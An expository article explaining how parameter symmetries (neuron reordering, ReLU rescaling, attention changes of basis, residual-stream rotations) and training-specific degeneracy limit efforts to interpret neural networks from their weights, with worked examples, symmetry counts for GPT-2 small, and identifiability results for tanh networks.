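# Parameter symmetries and degeneracy as limits on explaining neural networks from their weights

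## The same function from different weights

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are learned in training. Many different settings of the weights can give exactly the same output on every input. Some of these alternatives come from the network's design, or architecture. For example, two interchangeable units can swap places without changing the output. Others exist only because of the particular weights one network reached in training, or because some part of it is never active on its data.

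This matters in practice for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm inside a trained network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Anyone who attempts this from the weights has only one of many settings that compute the same function, and a statement that is true of that setting may be false of another.

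### The parts of a network

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron's output on a given input is its activation, and the neuron is active on that input when its output is above zero. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs. With its weights in a matrix W, one row per neuron, and its biases in a vector b, a ReLU layer computes ReLU(Wx + b) on an input x. Networks stack such layers, and the ones between input and output are called hidden layers.

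Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, the transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back to it. Some layers consist of ordinary neurons, and others consist of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. Each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices produce a score for each pair of positions, which sets how much the receiving position takes from the other. The value matrix extracts the information to be carried, and the output matrix maps it back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's behaviour depends only on the product of its query and key matrices and the product of its output and value matrices, so different matrices with the same products make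 the head behave identically.

A weight-level explanation accounts for how a network computes its outputs in terms of its weights, and not only its activations or behaviour. Its appeal is generality, since activations change with every input, whereas a weight describes the same direct effect of one unit on another whatever the input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes the goal as reading a network the way people read a computer program.

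Such explanations can be as small as a rule for a single weight. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero, recorded the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, had a language model write a short rule describing those places, and tested the rule on text not used to write it. One weight in a small model trained on simple stories mattered around words of speech such as "called" and "shouted". By their strictest count, 15% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights had a reliable rule in two models trained to have few nonzero weights, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

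### One function, three settings

The absolute value of a number makes a convenient test case, because two neurons without biases compute it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The input weights are 1 and −1, and both output weights are 1. At x = 3, the first neuron gives 3 and the second gives 0; at x = −3, these values are swapped. A reader of these weights might correctly conclude that the first neuron detects positive x and that the two neurons have weights of equal size.

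Swapping the two neurons, with each one's input and output weights moving together, leaves the output unchanged because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If we then double the input weight of the neuron that is now first and halve its output weight, we get ½ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x). At x = −3 this is ½ × 6 = 3, as before.

| Setting | First neuron (input, output) | Second neuron (input, output) | "First neuron detects positive x" | "Equal weights" |
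|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | true | true |
| After the swap | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | false | true |
| After the rescaling | −2, ½ | 1, 1 | false | false |

The network computes |x| in every row, and by the last row both findings are false.

Both moves also work for ReLU networks that compute functions other than |x|. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) gives the general argument. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices before and after a hidden layer, and let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result, and W₂Pᵀ ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x). Rescaling works because ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z) for any positive λ. A negative λ fails because it would swap ReLU's active and inactive sides. A layer of ten neurons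 has 3,628,800 orderings, and each neuron has its own scaling factor, which can take any positive value.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) note in *The Loss Kernel* that interpretability researchers usually assume a trained network's structure can be understood from its particular weights. They also note that ReLU rescaling undermines any method that relies on the absolute size of individual weights.

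Some statements do hold in all three rows. One neuron is active for positive x and one for negative x, and each neuron's output weight times the absolute value of its input weight is 1. Deleting the neuron that is active for negative x leaves ReLU(x) in every row, whatever that neuron's position or scale.

### Fibre, symmetry, orbit, invariant

θ denotes one complete setting of the weights, and f_θ denotes the function that the network computes with those weights. The realization map sends each θ to its f_θ. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses this map to describe when weights are redundant. The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings that map to it.

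To compute |x|, a network with input weights w₁ and w₂ and output weights a₁ and a₂ must have slope 1 for positive x and slope −1 for negative x. If w₁ and w₂ had the same sign, the output would be zero on one side, so one must be positive and the other negative. The slopes then require a₁|w₁| = 1 and a₂|w₂| = 1. These are the only constraints, so the fibre consists of two separate surfaces in the four-dimensional space of weights, one for each order of the neurons. Each surface is two-dimensional because the sizes of w₁ and w₂ remain free.

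A parameter symmetry is an invertible change T of the weights such that f_T(θ)(x) = f_θ(x) for every input x and every setting θ. The same rule must therefore work everywhere in weight space, not just at the network under study. Symmetries form a group, which means that applying one after another gives a further symmetry, that doing nothing counts as one, and that each has an inverse, as the swap is its own inverse and halving undoes doubling.

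The orbit of θ is the set of all settings reachable from it by members of a chosen group. Every orbit lies inside a fibre. In the example, the orbit is the whole fibre, because rescaling moves along each surface, the swap moves between the surfaces, and together they reach every point. In other cases, the orbit can be smaller than the fibre. Zhao and colleagues give the case of a single neuron computing ReLU(ax + b). With a = 0, it outputs zero everywhere whether b is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns the first setting into the second. A match like this, which the architecture's known symmetries do not explain, is a hidden symmetry. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that composing layers produces more hidden symmetries in deeper ReLU networks.

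An invariant is a quantity computed from the weights that has the same value everywhere on an orbit. Whether a quantity is invariant can depend on how it is defined. In a two-neuron network whose products differ, say 1 and 5, rescaling doesn't change "the product for the first neuron", but swapping the neurons does. Neither operation changes "the product for the neuron that is active on positive x".

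Which properties are invariant depends on the moves one allows, whether or not those moves form a group. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use wider orbits that also contain networks with added or duplicated neurons. In a three-neuron version of the example, ¼ReLU(x) + ¾ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons are active on the positive side, so "one neuron is active on each side of zero" is no longer true. Their invariants use the identity ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z, which splits each neuron into a bent part and a straight part. Each place where neurons bend has a total, which is the sum of output weight times the size of the input weight over all neurons that bend there. The straight parts of all the neurons add up to a single remainder. In the two-neuron version, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the total at zero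 is 1 + 1 = 2, which contributes 2 × ½|x| = |x|, and the straight parts ½x and −½x cancel. The three-neuron version has the same total and the same zero remainder. Theiss and colleagues prove that for one-hidden-layer networks of this type, two weight settings belong to the same wide orbit exactly when their totals and remainders agree.

### Four standards of "the same"

Equal output on every possible input is the strictest standard. Much research on trained networks uses a weaker one, often comparing networks only on a dataset, or comparing only their loss, which measures how bad an output is on a given example and which training tries to lower. Zhao and colleagues distinguish cases by whether the comparison covers all inputs or only a dataset, and by whether it concerns outputs or only loss. Small changes to the |x| network show how much these standards differ.

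1. **Same output on all inputs.** Swapping and rescaling meet this standard.
2. **Same output on given data.** Suppose that every x in the dataset is positive. Then ReLU(x) + 5ReLU(−x) agrees with |x| on all the data. At x = −1 it gives 5 instead of 1.
3. **Same loss on each example.** Some losses ignore part of the output. The survey's case is a loss that depends only on the inner product of the outputs for two inputs, so that rotating all outputs together has no effect on it. With a single output number the inner product is ordinary multiplication, and −|x| has the same loss as |x| on every pair.
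4. **Same average loss.** Suppose that the task was to compute 2|x|, that the data are x = 1 and x = −1, and that the loss is the absolute error. The network |x| misses by 1 both times. The network 2ReLU(x) is exactly right at x = 1 and misses by 2 at x = −1. Both average 1.

The first standard implies the other three. On a fixed dataset, the second implies the third, because the loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, and the third implies the fourth, because the average loss depends only on the individual losses. The examples show that none of the reverse implications holds in general. If the third standard instead covered all possible examples, as the survey's definition of loss symmetry does, the second would not imply it, because weights that give the same outputs on the given data can give different losses on other data.

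If a network has the lowest possible loss on every example, and only one output achieves that loss, then any other weights with the same average loss must give the same outputs on the data. In other cases, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) warn in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that weights with equal loss may implement different functions. They propose measuring change with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered and original weights on a dataset. It is zero exactly when the second standard holds. Between |x| and 2ReLU(x) on the two data points above, it is 1, although the average training loss is identical. The fourth standard is therefore too loose for explaining how a network computes its outputs, because it would treat a network that responds to both signs of x as equivalent to one that ignores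 negative x.

### Redundant description and degeneracy

Someone who reads weights faces two problems that need different remedies. The first is exact symmetry, which means that different weights can describe the same function. Swapping neurons, for example, in effect relabels them. Every network of a given architecture has these symmetries, trained or untrained, so an analyst can work them out from the architecture alone. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) accordingly treats them as group actions on the parameters that are independent of data and loss.

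Degeneracy is freedom to change a trained network's weights without changing its loss or its behaviour on the data. Exact symmetries such as rescaling fit this definition, and some authors use the word for them too. But a trained network can have further freedom that no exact symmetry explains. This further freedom depends on the particular weights and data, and *From Global to Local* (2025) lists several sources of it. If a ReLU neuron is never active on the data, its output weights can take any value. One that is always active on the data behaves like a linear unit. When two neurons have the same input weights, only the sum of their output weights matters.

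The difference changes the number of free directions in the |x| network. If the network must compute |x| for all inputs, its four weights have two free directions, both rescalings. If the data contain only positive x, the only remaining requirement is that the product of the active neuron's input and output weights equals 1, which leaves three free directions. The extra direction changes the strength of the neuron that is never active. It is not on any list of ReLU symmetries, and a single negative x in the data would remove it.

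A change to the weights can also preserve the output on some inputs but not on others. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method for finding directions in weight space along which parameters can be removed on some inputs without changing the output. In the |x| network, one neuron can be removed when x is positive and the other when x is negative, but neither can be removed for all x.

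Bushnaq and colleagues observe that known symmetries are the easier of the two problems, since for an attention head an analyst can study the product of the output and value matrices. They expect trained networks that generalise well to have additional degeneracy, based on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Restating a claim in terms of invariants does not remove this degeneracy. In the earlier example of ReLU(x) + 5ReLU(−x) trained only on positive x, the claim "the network weights negative inputs five times as heavily as positive ones" is about invariants and stays true under every swap and rescaling. But the training data did not determine the factor of five, and 1 or 50 would have fit equally well.

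## Listing the exact symmetries of an architecture

An analyst can list the exact symmetries of an architecture without looking at a single trained weight. The method is to take each fixed operation that stands between two weight matrices, find the changes to its input that pass through it, and undo them in the next matrix. Let σ be the operation and A an invertible matrix. A passes through σ if some other invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. Then A can go into the weights before σ, and the inverse of B into the weights after it:

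W₂B⁻¹ σ(AW₁x + Ab₁) = W₂B⁻¹B σ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁)

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the general form of this and called the set of matrices that pass through σ the intertwiner group of σ. In a network with several hidden layers, each layer can have its own A, so a weight matrix between two hidden layers can be multiplied on both sides.

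They also trained a small image classifier, multiplied the weights before one ReLU layer by a random matrix, froze everything up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when the matrix reordered and positively rescaled the neurons than when it was a random rotation. The next weight matrix can undo a reordering or a positive rescaling, but no choice of that matrix can undo a general rotation on every input.

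### Ordinary neurons

An activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which rules out mixing neurons. Suppose a matrix A replaced one neuron's input with the sum of two inputs, z₁ + z₂. For A to pass through ReLU, there would have to be fixed numbers b₁ and b₂ such that ReLU(z₁ + z₂) = b₁ReLU(z₁) + b₂ReLU(z₂) for all inputs. Setting z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0 gives b₁ = 1. But then at z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), every matrix that passes through ReLU, GELU or the sigmoid is a reordering combined with one multiplier per neuron.

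Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights and biases, leaves the network's function unchanged for any activation function the neurons share. The other symmetries, which multiply weights and biases by constants, can be studied one neuron at a time. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) defines a scaling symmetry as a pair of numbers (a, b) with σ(az) = bσ(z) for every z.

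For ReLU, a can be any positive number and b = a, which is the rescaling already used on the |x| network. A neuron's bias is multiplied by the same factor as its input weights. Each neuron can be rescaled independently, so a layer of n neurons has n continuous degrees of freedom.

Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the equation tanh(az) = b tanh(z) holds for a = b = −1. Flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. The only other nonzero solution is a = b = 1, since tanh levels off at ±1, which means b must be 1 or −1, and it takes each value only once, which means a must equal b. A layer of n tanh neurons has 2ⁿ sign patterns but no continuous rescaling symmetry.

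GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, is a smooth relative of ReLU defined by GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An exact rescaling would require GELU(az) = b·GELU(z), and therefore aΦ(az) = bΦ(z), for every z. At z = 0, both values of Φ are ½, so a = b. The condition then becomes Φ(az) = Φ(z), and because Φ always increases, a must be 1. For example, doubling the input from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from about 0.84 to about 1.95. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) accordingly excludes GELU layers from a list of exact rescalings in transformers.

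The test can miss symmetries that involve adding a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), has no multiplier other than 1, but it satisfies sigmoid(z) = 1 − sigmoid(−z). Flipping the signs of a sigmoid neuron's bias and all its input and output weights therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, provided we also add the old output weights to the next layer's biases.

### Gated layers

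Many recent language models replace the ordinary neuron layer with SwiGLU, a gated layer from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). It has three matrices, usually called gate, up and down, and computes

W_down(Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z). Each entry of the product is a channel, the counterpart of a neuron.

The up path contains no nonlinearity, so multiplying a channel's row of W_up by c multiplies the channel's value by c on every input, and dividing its column of W_down by c restores the output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) derives this with biases included. The up bias is also multiplied by c, while the gate and down biases stay the same. The derivation assumes c is positive, but a negative c also works because the two minus signs cancel. The gate can't be rescaled this way. Swish, like GELU,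 is z times an increasing function that equals ½ at zero, so the argument against rescaling GELU also applies to Swish.

Other changes would preserve the network's output but cannot be made through the weights alone. For example, one could rotate the whole vector of channel values and undo the rotation in W_down. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that the weights cannot fully absorb this rotation. It would have to act after the gating, so the network would need an extra operation at run time.

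An exact rescaling preserves the network's function but changes how it learns in further training. Multiplying the up weights by c divides their gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, by c. Ranking weights by gradient size therefore gives different results for equivalent networks. Kim rescaled matrix pairs in a partly trained language model with 123.8 million parameters and then resumed training. The validation loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than in the run without rescaling.

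### Attention heads

An attention head computes a query W_Q x_m for a receiving position m and a key W_K x_n for each source position n, where x_m and x_n are the normalized residual-stream vectors at those positions. The score is the inner product of query and key. Softmax turns the scores for position m into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, and the head uses them to average the values W_V x_n.

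No nonlinearity stands between the query and key matrices, so every invertible matrix passes through. Multiply W_Q by A and W_K by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of A's inverse. The score becomes

(AW_Q x_m)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀW_K x_n) = x_mᵀW_QᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀW_K x_n = x_mᵀW_QᵀW_K x_n

The value and output matrices have a similar freedom. A head's weighted average is linear in the values, so multiplying every value by an invertible matrix B multiplies the average by B, and replacing W_O with W_O B⁻¹ cancels this change. If queries, keys and values each have d_h entries, then A and B each have d_h² free entries. A head of width 64 therefore has 4,096 dimensions of symmetry for the query-key pair and another 4,096 for the value-output pair.

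The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so exchanging whole heads also leaves its function unchanged, provided that all four matrices of a head move together. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) describe each element of the combined group as an ordering of the heads together with two invertible matrices per head.

The key bias b_K can also be set to any vector without changing the attention output. It adds the term (W_Q x_m + b_Q)ᵀb_K to the score. This term depends on the receiving position but is the same for every source position. It has no effect because adding one constant to all of softmax's inputs does not change its output, a property that Zhao and colleagues list. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, mention these shifts of the key bias as a symmetry outside the permutations they study.

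The value bias adds only a constant to the output. The attention weights add up to 1, so the bias contributes W_O b_V wherever the head attends. Adding any vector v to the value bias and subtracting W_O v from the layer's output bias therefore leaves the output unchanged.

### Rotary positions and shared keys

These results assume that the model adds position information to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. Tran and colleagues prove that the fixed sinusoidal position vectors that older transformers add to their inputs do not change the symmetry group of attention. Most current models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which remove most of the query-key freedom.

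RoPE divides the d_h coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns every pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score now contains a rotation R that depends on the distance between the two tokens:

(W_Q x_m)ᵀR(W_K x_n)

After the change of basis, Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ are on opposite sides of the RoPE rotation R, so they cancel only if AᵀR = RAᵀ at every distance between tokens. Because RoPE rotates each pair of coordinates at a different rate, a matrix that meets this condition cannot mix pairs. It can only rotate each pair and scale it uniformly, which takes two parameters. With d_h/2 pairs, the symmetry group has d_h dimensions instead of d_h², or 128 instead of 16,384 for a head of width 128. Tran and colleagues describe this group as one nonzero complex number per pair. The value and output matrices keep their full symmetry because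 RoPE does not act on them.

With RoPE, the key bias also affects the attention weights. It adds (W_Q x_m + b_Q)ᵀR b_K to the score, and this term changes with the distance to the source token, so softmax no longer cancels it.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Every query matrix in the group must cancel any change of basis in the shared key matrix, so they must all use the same A. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves this when A is a rotation, and the same cancellation works for any invertible A. The value matrix likewise allows one B per group. Swapping query heads within a group, or swapping whole groups, leaves the network's function unchanged, but moving a single head to another group would pair it with the wrong keys.

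A layer can use both designs. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) compares the resulting query-key freedom, which is the number of groups times the head width, with that of a basic transformer, which is the number of heads times the square of the head width. In a layer with 32 query heads of width 128 that share 8 key-value heads, the query-key freedom is 8 × 128 = 1,024 dimensions, compared with 32 × 128² = 524,288 without either design. The value-output freedom falls only fourfold, to 131,072.

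### Rotating the residual stream

The symmetries so far stay inside one layer, but the residual stream has one that changes all the layers at once. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *SliceGPT* as a way to compress language models. They rotated the stream so that its least important directions lined up with single coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) and *QuaRot* (2024) both credit *SliceGPT* for the symmetry argument.

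The argument concerns transformers that normalize the residual stream before each layer uses it. RMSNorm, a common choice, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), so QᵀQ = I and Q preserves the length of every vector.

1. **Pass Q through the division.** The vectors x and Qx have the same length, so RMSNorm divides both by the same number. Without gains, RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x). Most other invertible matrices fail at this point because they stretch some vectors more than others.
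2. **Move the gains out of the way.** Take x = (3, 4) and divide by its length for simplicity, which gives (0.6, 0.8). With gains of 2 and 1, this becomes (1.2, 0.8), and a quarter turn takes it to (−0.8, 1.2). Turning first and applying the gains afterwards gives (−1.6, 0.6). The order matters, so the analyst multiplies the gains into the columns of the matrices that read the normalized vector and sets the gains themselves to 1.
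3. **Change every matrix attached to the stream.** Each matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding that turns tokens into vectors, gets Q on its left, as does each output bias. Each matrix that reads from the stream, including the unembedding that turns the last vector into token scores, gets Qᵀ on its right.
4. **Follow the stream through the network.** It starts as Qx instead of x. A reading matrix W now computes WQᵀQ RMSNorm(x) = W RMSNorm(x), so everything inside the layer is as before. The layer's original output z becomes Qz, and the sum is Qx + Qz = Q(x + z). The same happens at every layer until the unembedding removes Q.

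In practice, RMSNorm includes a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, prove that the first step stays exact with ε included if the gain is a single number shared by all coordinates. They built the symmetry into a system where a user rotates the vectors with a secret matrix before sending them to a server, which computes with weights rotated to match.

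All layers must share one rotation because of the sum in the fourth step. If a layer wrote with a different matrix Q′, the stream would contain Qx + Q′z, which is not a rotated copy of x + z. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, use a different basis for each layer, but they have to add a transition matrix to the residual connection. That changes the architecture, so separate rotations are not symmetries of the original network.

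RMSNorm also permits one overall change of scale. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the root mean square by the same number, so the division cancels it. We can therefore multiply everything written to the stream by the same positive factor without changing the normalized output. Unlike the rotation, this rescaling is an exact symmetry only when ε is zero.

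GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation commutes with this subtraction only if it maps the all-ones direction to itself or its opposite. In a stream of width d, the remaining d − 1 dimensions can still rotate freely. Ashkboos and colleagues remove the restriction by folding the subtraction into the writing matrices and the gains into the reading matrices. This turns a LayerNorm network into an equivalent RMSNorm network, which allows rotations in all d dimensions.

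This conversion points to another symmetry of LayerNorm networks. Every layer subtracts the average before it reads the stream, so whatever a layer writes along the all-ones direction has no effect. Adding any constant to every entry in a column of a writing matrix therefore leaves the output unchanged.

### The list in one table

In the table, P is a matrix that reorders neurons, n is the number of neurons or channels in a layer, d_h is the width of a head, and d is the width of the residual stream. A group of dimension zero consists of separate transformations, such as swaps, with no continuous path between them.

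| Part | Group | Action on the weights | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a shared activation | Reorderings | W₁, b₁, W₂ become PW₁, Pb₁, W₂Pᵀ | 0 (n! orderings) |
| ReLU neurons | Positive scalings | Input weights and bias × a, output weights ÷ a | n per layer |
| tanh neurons | Sign flips | Input weights, bias and output weights × −1 | 0 (2ⁿ patterns) |
| GELU neurons | No scalings | None beyond reordering | 0 |
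| SwiGLU channels | Nonzero scalings | Up weights and bias × c, down weights ÷ c | n per layer |
| Query-key pair | Invertible matrices | W_Q and b_Q by A, W_K and b_K by A⁻ᵀ | d_h² per head |
| Query-key pair with RoPE | A turn and a stretch for each coordinate pair | As above, with A restricted | d_h per key head |
| Value-output pair | Invertible matrices | W_V and b_V by B, W_O becomes W_O B⁻¹ | d_h² per value head |
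| Heads | Reorderings | All matrices and biases of a head move together | 0 |
| Key bias without RoPE | Shifts | b_K becomes b_K + v | d_h per key head |
| Value bias | Shifts | b_V becomes b_V + v, output bias loses W_O v | d_h per value head |
| Stream with RMSNorm | Orthogonal matrices | Writing matrices QW, reading matrices WQᵀ | d(d − 1)/2, once |
| Stream with LayerNorm | Orthogonal matrices that keep the all-ones direction | As above, with Q restricted | (d − 1)(d − 2)/2, once |
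| Writing matrices with LayerNorm | Shifts along the all-ones direction | Add one number to all entries of a column | One per column |

The query-key and value-output rows that count one matrix per head apply to ordinary attention. With grouped-query attention, the count is one matrix per group. The two rows for rotating the stream apply once the analyst has folded in the gains.

Such a list is easy to get wrong by hand. Kozyra and Bronstein found that an earlier graph encoding of attention allowed relabellings that change the function and left out others that preserve it. They wrote a program that traces a network's PyTorch code and works out which coordinates must move together. For GPT-2 small it finds 301 sets of coordinates that one can reorder independently: the residual stream, two sets for each of the 144 heads, and one set of neurons for each of the 12 layers. The program derives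 these reorderings and the exchanges of heads, but an analyst still has to find the continuous symmetries.

### Counting GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, heads of width 64, a stream of width 768 and 3,072 neurons per layer. It uses GELU, LayerNorm and added position vectors. Its neurons therefore have no continuous rescaling, and its heads keep their full query-key freedom. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counts the continuous symmetries from attention and from rotation of the stream:

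- Attention gives 144 heads × 2 pairs × 64² = 1,179,648 dimensions.
- Rotation of the stream gives 767 × 766 / 2 = 293,761 dimensions.

The total is 1,473,409, about 1.2% of the 124.4 million parameters that Kozyra and Bronstein give for GPT-2 small. (van Nierop reports 1.3%, based on an older figure of 117 million.) The count assumes that at least one matrix in each query-key pair and each value-output pair has full rank. If both matrices in a pair have lower rank, some changes of basis leave both unchanged, so the orbit has fewer dimensions.

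The key and value biases add 18,432 symmetry dimensions. The gains and offsets of the 24 LayerNorms inside the layers add 36,864, because changes to the weights and biases that follow can cancel changes to them. Shifting the columns of the writing matrices in the layers along the all-ones direction adds 46,080. With these included, the share is still below 1.3%.

The rotation term in van Nierop's count depends on letting the embedding and unembedding matrices change separately, but GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. The rotation argument folds the last gain into the unembedding alone, so the two matrices then differ and the network has to store them separately. If they must remain one matrix and the final gains are unequal, continuous rotation is no longer available in general, and attention alone gives 0.95%. Storing two matrices would add 38.6 million parameters and lower the original 1.2%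 to 0.9%.

These symmetries account for a smaller share of the weights in larger models. A layer of GPT-2 has about 12d² weights, and the changes of basis in its heads account for 2d × d_h of them, a fraction of d_h/(6d). This fraction falls as the residual stream (width d) gets wider, if the heads (width d_h) stay the same size. The rotation of the stream has about d²/2 dimensions regardless of depth, so its share falls as layers are added. Van Nierop gives a total of 0.7% for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.56 billion parameters, and 0.3% for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

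The LLaMA figure is too high because its formula includes the full query-key freedom for every head, which RoPE restricts. After correction, the value-output pairs contribute 83.9 million dimensions and the query-key pairs only about 0.7 million. Rotation adds 33.6 million and the SwiGLU channels 1.8 million, for a total of about 120 million, or 0.18% of the parameters.

Reorderings add no dimensions, but they multiply the number of separate copies of the same network. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3072! orderings of its neurons, a number with more than 9,000 digits, and 12! = 479,001,600 orderings of its heads. Each layer can be reordered independently of the others.

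Exact continuous symmetries account for only a small share of the dimensions of a transformer's weight space. Removing all of them from GPT-2 small would still leave nearly 99% of the dimensions. If a trained transformer has far more freedom in its weights than these symmetries provide, they cannot explain the excess.

A few symmetry dimensions can still affect many weights. Changing the basis in one head can alter every entry of its query and key matrices, and rotating the residual stream can alter nearly every entry of every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. A single entry of a query matrix therefore has no meaning based on the architecture alone, even though the freedom to change basis amounts to only about one parameter in a hundred. Any such meaning would have to come from training, which may favour some axes over others.

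## Checking whether the list is complete

The method above finds changes that pass through one operation at a time, but it cannot show that no other changes preserve the function. Showing this requires starting from the function and proving that every weight setting that computes it lies on a single orbit. A weight setting is identifiable if its fibre contains only its orbit.

No list of symmetries is complete for every setting of the weights. In *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model with two weights that computes abx. Multiplying a by a nonzero number and dividing b by the same number preserves the product. If ab is not zero, this rescaling can reach every setting with the same product. If ab = 0, the settings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) all compute the zero function, but no rescaling turns one into another. Tran, Guérand and colleagues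 therefore call a symmetry group maximal if it accounts for every pair of settings that compute the same function, outside an exceptional set defined by polynomial equations, here ab = 0. Such a set has zero volume, so randomly drawn weights almost never fall in it. But training may favour weights in or near the set.

### What a tanh network's function determines

The only exact symmetries listed for tanh neurons were reorderings and sign flips. Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network with one hidden layer has no others if it meets three conditions:

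1. Every neuron has a nonzero output weight.
2. Every neuron has a nonzero input weight.
3. No two neurons have the same input weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

Fefferman and Markel extended the result to deeper networks in 1993, adding conditions that exclude special relations among the weights. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of these theorems, two tanh networks that meet the conditions and compute the same function must also have the same architecture.

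In outline, the argument for one hidden layer uses complex numbers. tanh is smooth on the real line, so nothing there marks the contribution of a single neuron. But the network's values on the real line determine its extension to complex inputs, where tanh(z) has poles, points at which it goes to infinity, at z = ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on. For example, the poles of 3 tanh(2x − 2) nearest the real line are where 2x − 2 = ±iπ/2, which means x = 1 ± iπ/4.

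The upper pole's real part, 1, is the input at which the neuron's value crosses zero. Its height, π/4, equals π/2 divided by the size of the input weight, so that size is 2. Near this pole, the function behaves like 3/2 divided by the input minus the pole, and 3/2 is the output weight divided by the input weight. The input weight, bias and output weight are therefore either 2, −2 and 3 or −2, 2 and −3, which differ only by a sign flip.

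With several neurons, each contributes its own column of poles. If two columns fall on the same vertical line, the pole nearest the real line belongs to the neuron with the larger input weight, so one can subtract that neuron and continue with the rest. In a deeper network, the input to a second-layer neuron goes to infinity near each first-layer pole and reaches infinitely many poles of the second tanh. Second-layer poles therefore cluster around each first-layer pole, and these clusters can be used to identify the first-layer poles.

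### Spare neurons

A tanh network that breaks one of Sussmann's conditions is reducible, which means that a smaller network computes the same function. Its fibre is much larger than that of a network that meets the conditions. A two-neuron network that meets them has exactly eight equivalent settings, from two orderings and four sign patterns. But if a two-neuron network computes tanh(x), which needs only one neuron, the spare neuron can have an output weight of zero and any input weight and bias. It can also copy the first neuron, with output weights that add up to 1, or have an input weight of zero and contribute a constant that the output bias cancels. Each option gives a continuous family of settings, although tanh has no continuous symmetry.

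Spare neurons also connect settings that are otherwise separate. Zhao and colleagues report a 2021 proof by Şimşek and others that one extra neuron per layer connects all the reordered copies of a minimal tanh network. For example, a layer might have two needed neurons, A and B, and a spare with an output weight of zero. The spare's input weights and bias can be moved until they match A's, and A's output weight can then be gradually transferred to it. This frees A's old place. B can move there in the same way, and A can then move into B's old place. The two neurons have then swapped places through continuous changes that never alter the network's output. Farrugia-Roberts (2023) later characterized the sets of equivalent settings for tanh networks, including reducible ones.

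### A kink that can sit anywhere

ReLU networks can have extra freedom even when no neuron is spare. The reason is an identity that tanh does not satisfy, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Setting z = x − t gives

x = ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t

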